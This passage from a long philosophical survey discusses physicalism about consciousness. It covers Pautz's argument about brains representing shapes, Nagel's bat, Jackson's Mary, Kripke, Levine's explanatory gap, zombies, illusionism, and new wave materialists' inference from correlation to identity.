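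This shows that Kriegel and Mendelovici can't avoid relations altogether, but it may not show that they need a mysterious one. They could say that the relation holds because the brain has an experience of the round-thing kind and the tomato is round, much as two strangers can be the same height without any connection between them. They would still have to explain why N is an experience of the round-thing kind, which is a serious question that isn't answered by saying that representing isn't a relation.

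### The search for a physical relation

An identity theorist who accepts the first three steps has to find a physical relation that the lone brain could have to roundness. Pautz considers several candidates:

| Proposed relation | Pautz's objection |
|---|---|
| Round things normally cause N | Nothing is normal for a brain with no history or species |
| Round things would cause N if the brain had a human body | With other connections, triangles or the data in a computer would cause N |
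| Round things cause N in actual humans | The choice of humans is arbitrary |
| N produces behaviour that suits round things | The brain has no body, so it can't do anything |
| N is paired with roundness on a list of neural states and properties | Such a list doesn't explain what representing is |

Pautz thinks it would be bizarre if the lone brain could think about roundness only because of what happens in a species it has never met, though an internalist might not mind treating humans as the standard. The proposal also implies that if we turned out to be brains in vats and humans had never existed, none of our experiences would have been of round things.

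According to the list, a creature represents a property if it is in N and the property is roundness, or is in another neural state and the property is squareness, and so on. Hartry Field criticised a similar account of names, on which reference is just the relation that pairs "France" with France, "Eiffel Tower" with the Eiffel Tower, and so on. Even if every pair is correct, the account doesn't tell us what reference is. A further problem is that possible creatures with quite different brains might represent properties that aren't on the neural list. Also, many different lists agree about humans but disagree about aliens, and nothing determines which of them we mean by "represents". There would then be no fact about whether a given alien was aware of shapes or of something else. An identity theorist could accept that some questions about aliens have no answer, but it is harder to accept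 that this is one of them.

*Holistic Representationalism* proposes instead that relations among experiences help to determine their contents, so that physicalists don't have to treat representing as primitive. This looks more promising for an isolated brain, because its possible states might be arranged in the way that shapes are. But as with Churchland's colour spaces, the same arrangement can fit more than one set of things. An internalist would have to show that the arrangement of our spatial experiences fits only space.

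Identity theorists may also reject the demand for a relation, because they have already said that the experience is N, and an identity needs no further explanation. Pautz, following Field, calls this a double standard, because if a property such as having a headache has to be physical, a relation between a subject and a shape should have to be physical too.

### What remains of physicalism

Even if all five steps are correct, dualism doesn't follow. Pautz suggests that internalists could say that N *grounds* the relation to roundness. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first, as when an apple is coloured because it is red. If N grounds the relation to roundness, any brain in N must represent roundness, even though representing isn't identical to anything physical. Everything would still depend on the physical, as many physicalists require.

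The grounding view requires a large number of basic principles, each linking a neural state to a shape or colour. In the paper on armchair arguments, Pautz thought these "grounding danglers" were as unappealing as the dualist's extra laws of nature, the danglers that Smart had hoped to get rid of. They would also make brains peculiar, since the physical states of a car engine don't ground any irreducible relations. In later work he treats grounding as the most reasonable option for an identity theorist, and by 2023 he thinks the case for the stricter kind of physicalism is weak anyway. Papineau grants that Pautz's view is coherent but calls it "explanatorily empty". He would rather give up step 2 than accept a relation that nobody can explain.

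How much of the identity theory survives depends on how one reads step 2. If it means only that the tomato experience can't occur without representing roundness, the experience could still be identical to N, and N would ground the further fact that it represents roundness. But in the exchange with Papineau, Pautz defines the experience partly in terms of roundness. In that case the experience can't be N, because N is defined only in terms of neurons and their activity.

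The argument is strongest against philosophers like Block, who accept internalism and think that some experiences have spatial content by their nature. They have to find a physical relation that nobody has yet described, or give up the view that everything mental is identical to something physical. Step 4 is less secure than Pautz suggests. He rules out an internalist reduction partly because he thinks no general rule leads from the intrinsic features of neural states to the properties they represent. Yet when he defends grounding, he hopes that neuroscientists will discover systematic connections of much the same sort, which would let them tell from someone's brain which shapes that person seems to see. If they found such a rule, an identity theorist could propose that representing a shape just is being in a state that the rule pairs with that shape. Pautz could reply that a rule for human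 brains needn't work for every possible creature, but nobody yet knows how general such a rule would be.

### A different problem from the explanatory gap

The explanatory gap concerns why N feels the way it does. Even if new wave materialists are right to trace the gap to our concepts, they still need something physical that both the phenomenal concept and the neuroscientific concept pick out. They can cite N for the experience as a whole, but Pautz argues that they have nothing physical to cite for the relation between the lone brain and roundness.

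Tracking theorists are in the opposite position. They can offer a physical relation, since round things normally cause the brain state of someone who sees a tomato. But they can't explain why a state that tracks a certain way of reflecting light should make the tomato look red rather than green.

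## Arguments that neural accounts leave out subjective experience

Since the 1970s, several philosophers have argued that no account of the brain could explain why a tomato looks red, or why it looks like anything at all. Some concluded that experience isn't physical, and others only that we don't understand how it could be. Their arguments start from what a person could know, explain or conceive, so they are meant to hold however much neuroscientists discover. New wave reductionists, above all Paul and Patricia Churchland, think nobody can know in advance what neuroscience will be unable to explain.

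### What it is like to be a bat

Thomas Nagel's example, from 1974, was the bat. A bat finds insects in the dark by making high-pitched sounds and listening for the echoes. Nagel thought there must be something it is like for a bat to do this, but it may not be like anything that people experience. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Only creatures with a similar point of view can fully grasp what an experience is like.
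2. Creatures with quite different points of view could all grasp the physical facts about a brain.
3. So the physical facts about a bat's brain don't tell us what it is like to be a bat.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* explains that, on Nagel's view, we may have good reason to believe that consciousness is physical and still not know what it is like to be a bat. Nagel didn't conclude that physicalism is false.

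Kathleen Akins replied in 1993 by looking at what neuroscientists had learned about bats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that many seemingly open questions about bat experience depend on unanswered questions about bat brains, such as what various patterns of cortical activity do when the bat is active. John Biro made the related point that Nagel's example already treats physiology as a guide to experience, since we think a bat's experience is very different from ours partly because its physiology is different.

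Physiology could probably tell us a good deal about a bat's experience. If two echoes produced very similar activity in a bat's cortex, the research on human smell would suggest that they sound alike to the bat. But Nagel could accept this and say that we still don't know how either echo sounds to it. Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, concedes that some of a bat's experiences may well be beyond human imagination. He attributes this to our brains, which may lack some of the machinery a bat's brain has. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the bat's experiences aren't physical, but it doesn't refute Nagel's more modest conclusion.

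Churchland also finds an argument in Nagel's paper that doesn't depend on bats. I know the qualities of my sensations by introspection, but I don't know the properties of my brain states that way, so the two must be different. Churchland compares this to arguing that aspirin isn't acetylsalicylic acid because John knows that aspirin relieves pain but doesn't know that acetylsalicylic acid does. Nagel told him in correspondence that he meant something stronger, that nobody *could* know brain states by introspection. This makes the argument valid, but if sensations are brain states, people have been introspecting their brain states all along without realising it, so the stronger premise assumes what Nagel wants to prove.

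### Mary and the tomato

Frank Jackson's version of the problem, from 1982, is about human experience, so we can't blame the lack of a bat's machinery. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She studies colour vision through a black-and-white television until she knows every physical fact about it. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, gives the general form of such arguments. Applied to Mary, it is:

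1. Mary knew all the physical facts about colour vision before she left.
2. She couldn't have worked out from them what it is like to see red.
3. If a fact supervenes on the physical facts, someone who knew all of those could in principle work it out.
4. So what it is like to see red doesn't supervene on the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

Churchland objects that "knows about" changes its meaning. In the room, Mary knows about colour vision the way a reader knows the contents of a textbook. She lacks a representation of red in whatever non-linguistic medium the brain uses for sensory information. So she may be able to know about a single brain state in two ways. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow had already raised a similar objection. On their account, when Mary sees the tomato she gains abilities, such as being able to imagine red and recognise it by sight, but no information.

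The ability reply seems too narrow. Someone looking at an unusual shade of red knows what it is like to see it, even if a minute later they can't imagine it or tell it from similar shades. Churchland avoids this difficulty because he needs only some difference between the two kinds of knowledge. But Mary also seems to learn a fact she had missed about other people, which is what they were experiencing all along when they looked at tomatoes. New wave materialists say that this is an old fact under a new concept. Laurence BonJour, who restates the argument to answer Churchland, thinks it applies just as well to what a person is thinking about.

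Churchland also thinks the argument would refute dualism as well as physicalism. If minds were made of a non-physical substance called ectoplasm, and Mary had learned everything about how it works, she still wouldn't know what it is like to see red. Jackson answered in 1986 that a dualist needn't believe that anyone could learn all the facts about experience from lectures on a black-and-white television, whereas a physicalist seems committed to this. List accepts something close to Churchland's result. He argues that first-person facts don't follow from any third-person facts, and that this refutes standard versions of dualism along with physicalism.

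Churchland's boldest reply is that Mary might be able to imagine red before she sees it. A skilled musician who hears the name of an unfamiliar chord can imagine how it will sound, and then pick it out from three or four that someone plays. An untrained listener hears no parts in a chord, and colours don't seem to have parts either. Churchland (2011) describes philosophers who think that such "qualitative simples" can never be reduced. But if the visual system codes each colour by three quantities, a colour may be like a three-note chord. If Mary had learned to describe her own experiences in neural terms, she might recognise her first sight of red as, say, a spiking frequency of 90 hertz, the kind that a tomato would cause.

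The musician, however, has heard the separate notes before. Mary has seen only black, white and grey, so in Churchland's own model of colour vision two of the three "notes" have never varied in her experience. She is more like someone who has heard only drums and has to imagine a chord. Even if she named her first experience of red correctly, that wouldn't show she had known beforehand what it would be like.

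Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, takes almost the opposite line. Her Mary lacks the cones for seeing green. Experiencing green requires certain activity in visual areas such as V4, and Churchland sees no reason to expect that learning facts about V4 would produce it, just as learning all about pregnancy doesn't make anyone pregnant. This seems to be the better reply, because it explains why Mary wouldn't know what green looks like even if physicalism were true. But accepting it means giving up Paul Churchland's hope that a complete neuroscience would tell her.

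Jackson later changed his mind. In 1982 he had concluded that the qualities of experience have no physical effects. If so, they can't make Mary gasp when she sees the tomato, and it is hard to see how her gasp, or anyone's belief in these qualities, could be evidence for them. By 2003 he agreed with Dretske and Tye that an experience gets its character from how it represents the world. On this view, Mary enters a new kind of representational state but doesn't learn about a new kind of property. She seems to learn about one because we mistake the redness that an experience represents for a quality of the experience itself.

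### Can pain come apart from how it feels?

Saul Kripke's argument, which he gave in lectures in 1970, relies on his principle that if two things are identical, neither could exist without the other. He compared pain with heat:

1. It seems that C-fibres could fire without any pain.
2. If pain is C-fibre firing, this is impossible, and identity theorists have to explain why it seems possible.
3. The usual explanation, as with heat, is that a thing can come apart from the way it feels to us.
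4. Pain can't come apart from the way it feels.
5. So identity theorists can't use the usual explanation, and unless they find another, we should reject the identity.

People who think they can imagine molecular motion without heat are really imagining molecular motion that doesn't feel hot to anyone. That is possible, since a stove could be hot even if no creature could feel it. But a state that doesn't feel like pain isn't pain. Kripke argued that God only had to make molecules move to create heat, though he had to do more for anyone to feel it. Making C-fibres fire doesn't seem to be enough to create pain, because God would also have to make the firing hurt.

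Patricia Churchland (1995), in *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, replies to John Searle, who similarly held that in awareness the appearance and the reality are inseparable. She argues that scientists accept an identity when it gives them simpler and more coherent explanations. She uses a Betty Crocker microwave cookbook to illustrate how an identity can be missed. According to the cookbook, microwaves make water molecules move faster and bump into each other, and the friction causes heat. This explanation treats heat as something the motion produces, rather than as the motion itself. Someone could defend that view with enough effort, but it would make everything else about heat harder to explain. Churchland predicts that awareness will likewise turn out to be a pattern of activity in neurons. She compares the insistence that appearances are beyond correction to the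 old conviction that "down" is the same direction everywhere.

Her reply gives a reason to accept an identity once the evidence favours it, but it doesn't explain why this identity, unlike the one for heat, still seems as if it could be false after we separate the thing from the feeling of it. Paul Churchland has tried to separate pain itself from how it seems. Suppose interrogators keep touching a captured spy's back with a hot iron and then secretly use an ice cube. For a moment the spy would probably mistake the sensation for another pain. This may show that people can misjudge what they are feeling, but Kripke can allow that. He only needs to claim that a state which doesn't hurt isn't pain. New wave materialists accept this claim and look instead to our concepts to explain why the identity seems as if it could be false.

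### The explanatory gap

In 1983 Joseph Levine drew a weaker conclusion from similar considerations. Even if pain is C-fibre firing, he thought, saying so doesn't explain why it hurts:

1. If we have a good explanation of something, we can deduce from it that the thing occurs.
2. We can't deduce from any description of a brain that its owner is having a certain experience.
3. So no description of a brain explains the experience.

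The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first step with lightning. Once we know that lightning is just an electrical discharge, and that conditions in the atmosphere were right for one, we can deduce that there was lightning. Levine allowed that we can deduce only a probability when an outcome depends on chance, and that a deduction can fail because we haven't described the mechanism fully. But with experience, he thought, the question stays open however much detail we add. This is a claim about what we can explain, and it doesn't imply that anything non-physical exists.

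Churchland responded to such demands in a 1985 paper. The theory of water molecules implies that water scatters light of certain wavelengths, but nobody can deduce from it that water is blue, because the word "blue" doesn't belong to the theory. "Temperature" doesn't belong to the theory of molecular motion either. A culture might have used different concepts for the same things, and it would be unreasonable to expect physicists to predict which ones people adopted. In Churchland's view, neuroscientists need only find properties that behave as the qualities of experience do.

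That defeats the demand for a deduction without definitions, but Levine can make a weaker demand that allows them. Chalmers uses the example of genes. A gene is whatever transmits hereditary traits, and regions of DNA turn out to do that, so genes are regions of DNA. The deduction works, even though "gene" isn't a term from chemistry, because we know what a gene has to do. To deduce pain in the same way, we would have to define it completely by what it does, but a list of the things pain does seems to leave out how it feels.

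Another reply is that scientific explanations don't have to be deductions. McKilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, distinguishes explaining something from giving people the feeling that they understand it. Snowflakes have six sides because of the angle between the two hydrogen atoms in a water molecule. A four-year-old who hears this won't feel that she understands snowflakes any better. She might be satisfied to hear that elf-like creatures make snowflakes in the clouds and like the number six, even though this doesn't explain the shape.

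According to McKilliam, philosophers of science tend to ask whether a theory lets people predict and control a phenomenon, and they put little weight on whether it gives people a feeling of understanding. Suppose doctors could tell from a brain scan exactly when a patient was in pain, what sort of pain it was and how to stop it. By that standard they would have explained a lot about pain, even if they still found it mysterious that brain activity should hurt.

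McKilliam doesn't think this removes the original problem. In other sciences, facts about a mechanism seem to entail facts about what it produces, even though scientists rarely write out the deduction, but facts about the brain don't seem to entail facts about experience. Philosophers can reasonably wonder why. There is also a practical obstacle to achieving prediction and control. To test a theory of consciousness in hard cases, such as the disconnected hemispheres, researchers would already need to know who or what is conscious, and they have no "consciousness meter".

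### Zombies

A philosophical zombie is physically exactly like a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experience. David Chalmers made zombies famous with *The Conscious Mind* (1996). His argument, in outline, is:

1. We can coherently conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience.
2. If we can coherently conceive of such a world, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, experience doesn't supervene on the physical, and physicalism is false.

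The zombie world has the same tomatoes and the same evolutionary history as ours, so the brains in it track red things as well as ours do. The zombie argument therefore threatens tracking theories as much as the identity theory. So does Jackson's argument, since Mary could learn about tomatoes and evolution as well as brains. Neither argument helps to decide between internalism and externalism.

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, while others deny that anyone can coherently conceive of them. Patricia Churchland attacks the inference from conceivability to possibility. She repeats Francis Crick's comment that one might as well imagine a world where gases don't get hot although their molecules are moving fast. Nobody would take the ability to imagine such a world as evidence about temperature.

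She also accuses those who think consciousness is beyond neuroscience of arguing from ignorance. Her high school biology teacher couldn't imagine how dead molecules could make a living thing, and concluded that biologists would never explain life. People are also bad at judging which problems are hard. Before 1953 many biologists thought they had to learn how proteins fold before they could explain inheritance, but the discovery of DNA's structure allowed them to explain inheritance first.

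These are good reasons not to infer much from the present state of neuroscience. But Chalmers gives a reason to expect that further progress won't explain experience either. Neuroscientists explain how the brain's parts are arranged and what they do. Chalmers calls questions about attention, memory, verbal report and other functions the "easy problems". He thinks that after solving them all we could still ask why these functions come with experience, which he calls the "hard problem".

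Churchland objects that by drawing the line there, Chalmers rules out by definition theories on which functions such as attention are a crucial part of consciousness. There is evidence for such theories, since people can be unaware of a stimulus until they attend to it. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1997) answers a similar argument by Daniel Dennett with an analogy borrowed from Gregg Rosenberg. Perhaps nothing of a colour is left if you take away its hue, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might require attention and still be more than attention.

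### The comparison with light

The Churchlands' more general answer is that people could once have said the same about light. Paul Churchland developed it in "The Rediscovery of Light" (1996). He imagines a nineteenth-century philosopher who hears that light is electromagnetic waves and objects that the theory leaves out luminescence, or light itself. As Chalmers describes the paper, this philosopher can copy each of the modern arguments:

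| Argument about experience | Copy about light |
|---|---|
| Physical facts leave out the subject's point of view | Electromagnetism leaves out light's visibility |
| Mary knows all about the brain but not what red is like | A blind Mary knows all about the waves but not what light is like |
| A world physically like ours could lack experience | A world with the same waves could be completely dark |

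We now know that the imaginary philosopher is wrong, although it may have been hard at the time to conceive how waves could be light. Churchland thinks Nagel, Jackson and Chalmers are in the same position as that philosopher.

Chalmers replies that the parallel arguments about light all rely on the experience of seeing. The blind Mary lacks visual experience. The dark world makes sense only if the waves travel as usual there and nobody sees anything. If "luminescence" means something other than the waves and the experience of seeing them, nobody ever had any reason to believe in it.

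We can test the comparison by listing what people knew about light before the electromagnetic theory. Light travels in straight lines, casts shadows, bends when it enters water, spreads into colours in a prism, warms whatever absorbs it and makes it possible to see. These are all things that light *does*, and electromagnetic waves of the right lengths do them too. Once physicists had shown this, any remaining difficulty in conceiving of light as waves was due to a lack of imagination, not a gap in the physics.

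Churchland's definition of reduction fits the case of light well. Roughly, one property reduces to another when the second has all the effects that the old theory attributes to the first. If we also identify pain by its causes and effects, then it could reduce to neural activity just as light reduced to waves. But the two sides disagree about whether that would capture everything about pain, so the example of light can't settle the dispute.

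In his 1985 paper, Churchland denied that physicists ever set aside the way things appear. He says an apple's redness is the way its surface reflects light at three wavelengths, so physicists have already reduced redness as a property of the apple. He thinks neuroscientists can reduce the qualities inside the observer just as directly. But even if he is right about apples, he has only identified which property of the apple people respond to, not explained why the response feels like anything. Chalmers thinks physicists reasonably put that question off, but that nobody can do so when the subject is experience.

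A reductionist could still hope that the concept of experience will change. Patricia Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, lists concepts that once seemed secure but were later abandoned, such as demonic possession in medicine and the crystal spheres of early astronomy. *Scientifically Induced Conceptual Change?* discusses the argument that electromagnetic theory changed the concept of light. If the concept of experience changed in a similar way, people might no longer see a gap, either because they had found the answer or because they had stopped asking the question.

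The comparison does support a weaker point, that people can fail to conceive of things that are true. But the history supports even this less than the Churchlands suggest. Chalmers points out that the vitalists, who thought living things needed some special force, wanted to know how a merely physical system could perform the functions of growing, adapting and reproducing, which biologists later explained.

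### Do zombies get harder to imagine?

The Churchlands also argue that zombies seem conceivable mainly to people who know little about the brain. Their best example is the set of circuits that connect the thalamus with the cortex. Patricia Churchland describes a hypothesis by Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues about two groups of these circuits. One runs through the intralaminar nuclei, a ring of cells in the thalamus with connections to the whole cortex, and provides a unifying context. The other supplies particular contents, such as signals that began in the eyes. According to the hypothesis, the two groups relate differently in each state:

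- In a waking person, they oscillate together at about 40 cycles a second and respond to the senses.
- In dreaming, they still oscillate together but mostly ignore the senses.
- In deep sleep, they come apart, and awareness disappears.

Some evidence from brain damage fits the idea that the intralaminar nuclei play a role in awareness. Patients with small lesions around these nuclei on one side may be unaware of anything on the opposite side of the body, and patients with lesions on both sides hardly respond. But Churchland notes that such damage is very unlikely to affect these nuclei alone.

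In Paul Churchland's theory, the recurrent connections that matter for consciousness are loops between the thalamus and the cortex. According to a commentary from the technology think tank IEET, he thinks the theory is probably wrong in its neurological details but right to look to loops of this kind. He used the loops to explain selective attention, the effects of short-term memory on experience and vivid dreams in REM sleep, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Churchlands claim that someone who has learned how these circuits work can no longer imagine them working without such features, and can only *say* that they are imagining it.

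Understanding neural loops may make it harder to imagine them running without the functions they support. Anyone who understands how a loop keeps a signal going can't imagine the loop running normally while the signal dies out at once. But a zombie has these functions too. Its loops keep signals going, and it pays attention, remembers what it has just heard, and gives a lively report of its dreams when it wakes up. The creature that has become harder to imagine has our circuits and lacks these functions, so it isn't a zombie. Vivid dreaming is the only one of these features that is plainly a matter of experience, and it isn't obvious why knowing about the loops should make it harder to imagine them running in a sleeper who experiences nothing.

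Evidence from lesions doesn't help much here either, because Chalmers accepts that experience depends on the brain under the actual laws of nature. A later theory might still have the effect the Churchlands predict, but until somebody has one, their claim is a forecast about what people will find conceivable.

### Denying that there is anything to explain

Illusionists reply that the critics have described something that doesn't exist. *Susan Blackmore's illusionism* (2022), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, explains that strong illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Dennett deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. The post contrasts them with Susan Blackmore, who thinks consciousness exists but isn't what it seems, and suggests that they differ mostly over definitions. On the strong view, people see tomatoes and react to injuries, but they mistakenly think their sensations have private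 qualities that no description could capture.

Illusionists can argue for this from what people say. Chalmers (2018) calls it the "meta-problem" to explain why people report that consciousness is puzzling. Making such a report is a piece of behaviour, so if physical processes explain all behaviour, they explain the reports as well. An illusionist can then reason:

1. Processes in the brain fully explain why people believe that their experiences have special qualities.
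2. So people would believe this even if there were no such qualities.
3. So the belief is no evidence that the qualities exist.

The argument is awkward for property dualists, who would have to say that people know their experiences in some more direct way than by having beliefs that the experiences cause. It resembles the worry about Mary's gasp that troubled Jackson. Identity theorists can reject step 2. If the painfulness of a headache is one of the brain processes that make a person believe in it, then without the painfulness the person might not have had the belief. Papineau suggests, more simply, that people find consciousness puzzling because nobody can derive the facts about experience from physical facts. He finds it strange that Chalmers leaves this off his list of possible explanations.

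The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion of pain would still be pain, since a tooth that seems to hurt does hurt. Illusionists answer that a tooth "seeming" to hurt is just the brain representing it in a certain way. This answer is consistent, but very hard to believe while in pain. Dennett reports that when he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities to explain, such as his ability to be moved to tears. Chalmers replies that this list omits the most obvious items, including the emotion itself and the whole visual field. Each man appeals to his own introspection, which gives the other little reason to change his mind.

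The Churchlands expected science to eliminate beliefs and desires, but not sensations, which Paul Churchland wanted to reduce. Patricia Churchland complains that Dennett treats an explanation of what people report as if it explained what they experience. She doubts that "experience" picks out a well-defined class. She accepts that it is like something to drop a brick on one's foot, but finds it less clear whether it is like anything to move one's eyes or to know which way is up. Still, one clear case is enough to raise the problem of explaining subjective experience.

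### What philosophers and others believe

David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. List reports that 51.9% of respondents described themselves as physicalists and 32.1% as non-physicalists. A little over a third of respondents said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, about a quarter that they are possible, and about one in six that they are inconceivable. Even if everyone who said zombies are inconceivable is a physicalist, they make up only about a third of the physicalists, so most physicalists don't reject the first step of the zombie argument, which is that zombies are conceivable.

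The share who found zombies inconceivable was about the same in a similar survey in 2009. A decade of neuroscience doesn't seem to have made zombies harder for philosophers to imagine. This is weak evidence against the Churchlands, though, because few of the respondents are likely to have studied the brain closely in that time.

Chalmers also mentions informal surveys in which a large majority said that something more than functions needs explaining, even at Tufts University, where Dennett taught. The results suggest that belief in the hard problem doesn't come only from reading philosophers like Chalmers. Patricia Churchland would answer that people were once just as sure that parallel lines could never meet in real space.

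## Identity between experience and brain state as the best explanation

New wave materialists agree with Kripke, Levine and Chalmers that zombies are conceivable and that nobody can deduce from a description of a brain how its owner feels. But they still think that each type of experience is a type of physical state. They argue that if pain is a certain brain state, that would best explain why the two always occur together. They also use a theory of concepts to explain why the identity would seem false to us even if it were true.

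### From correlation to identity

The inference starts from the Correlation Thesis in *In Defense of New Wave Materialism*, which is step 1 below. Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, sets out the argument in a form adapted from the philosopher Jared Bates. Slightly simplified, it is:

1. For every type of conscious state there is a type of physical state such that a being is in the one if and only if it is in the other, and this isn't an accident.
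2. If each type of conscious state is identical to its physical partner, that would explain why step 1 is true.
3. No other explanation is as good.
4. So the identities are true.

Nobody has established the first step. The research found several brain areas whose activity rises with people's pain ratings, but the first step requires a single type of state that is present whenever any being, including an octopus or a newborn baby, is in pain. McLaughlin makes this requirement easier to satisfy by allowing functional states as well as physical ones. But if humans and octopuses shared only a functional state, the resulting theory would be closer to Putnam's than to Place's.

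Step 1 also doesn't require the physical state to be inside the head. A tracking theorist could use the same inference to identify seeing red with being in a state that has the function of detecting red surfaces. So even if the inference succeeds, it supports reduction but not internalism.

If step 1 is true and pain always occurs with a brain state N, one rival to identity is that a common cause produces both. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both, and we can check this by moving the needle by hand, which doesn't bring on a storm. But when surgeons pass a current through the cortex, the patient's experience changes, even though the current bypasses the usual causes. This suggests that activity in the cortex isn't merely a side effect of whatever causes the experience.

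N might instead cause pain, or be one part of a larger process that is the pain. The philosopher Brandon Towl uses research on thirst and the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, to argue that relations other than identity can explain the correlations neuroscientists find. Ruling out those alternatives requires more neuroscience, and some of them still allow pain to be identical to a different physical state.

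Property dualists propose that a basic law of nature links N with pain. This fits the correlations perfectly, but it brings back the danglers that Smart objected to. Hill and McLaughlin prefer identity because it makes these extra laws unnecessary. McLaughlin appeals to the simplicity and coherence of our theories as a whole, and doesn't expect an experiment to decide the matter.

### Does an identity explain a correlation?

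Kim attacked this inference in 2005, in a chapter called *Explanatory Arguments for Type Physicalism and Why They Don't Work*. As Eronen reports, Kim argued that a correlation needs two things. If pain is N, there is only one thing, so the identity removes the correlation instead of explaining it. Kim added that scientists normally explain correlations by finding a common cause or a single underlying process, not by identifying the correlated properties with each other.

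McLaughlin replies that the word "correlation" appears only in the title of the Correlation Thesis. The thesis itself pairs pain with N without implying that they are two things. Defenders of the inference also use everyday examples of identity. If a detective notices that Bill Sikes is in the neighbourhood whenever the burglar is, she can account for this by supposing that Sikes is the burglar. Whether we say that she has explained the pattern or shown that there was never a pattern involving two men, her observations are evidence about who the burglar is, so Kim's objection seems to be mostly about the word "explain".

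McLaughlin also gives an example from physics. When Maxwell calculated that electromagnetic waves travel at about the speed of light, he conjectured that light consists of such waves. McLaughlin thinks this identity explains why light is present exactly when the right kind of electromagnetic waves are present.

Eronen agrees that identities can explain things in science, but points out that Maxwell wanted to explain why light and electromagnetic waves have the same speed, not why they occur together. The conjecture that light is an electromagnetic wave also led to new tests, and in the 1880s Hertz found that electromagnetic waves reflect, refract and interfere as light does.

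Eronen gives a similar example from research on vision. In 1969 Horace Barlow and William Levick reported odd cells in the cat's retina. They made up less than 1% of the retina's output cells, responded sluggishly, and fired more in brighter light. Decades later, other researchers found output cells that contain a pigment called melanopsin. These are also rare and sluggish, and respond more strongly to brighter light. The two groups are very probably the same cells, and biologists can test this by checking whether each group has the other's properties.

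Two properties can be different even if they always occur together. In Eronen's example, an animal has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but nobody would conclude that these are the same property. Eronen thinks the identity of pain with a brain state is supposed to explain only why the two occur together, and that it leads to no test whose result a property dualist would predict differently.

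This is a serious objection to inferring identity from correlation alone, but an identity theorist has more evidence. The felt strength of pain and the firing of certain neurons rise together as a stimulus gets hotter. More importantly, pain seems to make people pull their hands away from a hot stove, and so does the neural activity. If pain is that neural activity, we should expect both facts. If a law merely links the two, then either the pain doesn't cause the movement or the movement has two causes, each of which would have been enough.

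Eronen denies that experiences and brain states have the same causal role, because experience resists definition by its causes and effects. But pain can have effects even if they don't define it. A dualist can still accept that pain has no effects, so no experiment can prove the identity. Even so, the argument from effects is a better reason to favor the identity than the correlation between pain and brain state N.

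### Two ways of thinking about one state

Simplicity is a good reason to accept an identity only if there isn't a better reason to reject it. Kripke objected that the brain state N seems able to occur without pain. New wave materialists deny that conceiving of this shows that it is possible.

To make this denial plausible, they need an account of our concepts. In *Deconstructing New Wave Materialism* (also published in Slovene as *Dekonstrukcija novovalovskega materializma*, 2018), Horgan and Tienson list three requirements for this account. It must make the concept of pain different enough from any concept of a brain state that we can conceive of either without the other, do justice to what having an experience is like, and leave open that the two concepts pick out the same property.

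Hill and McLaughlin base their account on a distinction between two kinds of imagination, which they took from a footnote by Thomas Nagel. Lewtas (2014) explains in *What New Wave Materialists Can't Say* that, on this account, we imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state somewhat like being in pain, and we imagine a brain state by imagining that we perceive it. Nobody sees neurons firing with the naked eye, so Hill adds that we may instead imagine the evidence for it, such as a trace on a screen, or picture a scientific model.

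Because these two kinds of imagination work independently, we can picture the trace without imagining any pain, and we could do so even if the pain and the firing were one state. Hill and McLaughlin conclude that our ability to do this is no evidence that the pain and the firing are distinct.

On Loar's view, a phenomenal concept is an ability to recognise one of our own states when it recurs. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains this with a cactus. Someone can learn to recognise a certain sort of cactus and think "there's one of those" without knowing any botany. A botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same plant, and neither could work out just by thinking that the two concepts match. However, we recognise the cactus by how it looks, which is an accidental feature of the plant, whereas we recognise pain by the feeling itself.

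Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. A quotation contains the word it refers to. Similarly, a person can think about an experience by having it, or recreating it in imagination, and using it to fill the blank in "the experience: ___". If the experience is a brain state, the thought contains a brain state, but the thinker doesn't think of it as one.

Papineau also used this account to explain why even people who have never heard of zombies or Mary tend to feel that mind and brain are distinct. When we think of seeing red by how it feels, the thought includes something like the experience, but a thought about neurons in the visual cortex doesn't. A theory about neurons therefore seems to leave the experience out. But a thought needn't contain what it is about, just as a thought about the Eiffel Tower doesn't contain the tower.

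Some time after seeing her first red rose, Mary could truly think "I am not having *that* experience now, or even imagining it." This is a problem for the quotational account, on which the thought would have to contain the experience or a recreation of it, and so could never be true. Papineau therefore revised the account in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, which compares phenomenal concepts with the concepts we use to think about things we have perceived. A person who sees an unfamiliar bird in the garden stores a sensory template of it, collects information under that template, and can later wonder whether the bird was a migrant. On the revised account, Mary can likewise think about the experience without having or recreating it.

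In *Using Phenomenal Concepts to Explain Away The Intuition of Contingency*, Shea thinks Loar and Papineau misidentify the source of the feeling that mind and brain are distinct. Both suppose that thinking of an experience by how it feels is vivid in a way that scientific thinking is not. Shea argues that psychological data undermine this, because such vividness isn't peculiar to phenomenal concepts. He suggests that the feeling persists because most people have only limited ways of applying their phenomenal concepts. Unlike most theories in this area, his comes with proposed tests.

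### Horgan and Tienson's argument

Horgan and Tienson argue that new wave materialists can't satisfy all three requirements at once. Their argument, which resembles an earlier one by Stephen White, has three premises:

1. When we think of an experience under a phenomenal concept, we think of it otherwise than as a physical or functional property.
2. When we do this, we think of it directly, as it is in itself.
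3. If a concept presents a property as it is in itself, and presents it otherwise than as physical or functional, then the property isn't physical or functional.
4. So what it is like to have an experience isn't a physical or functional property.

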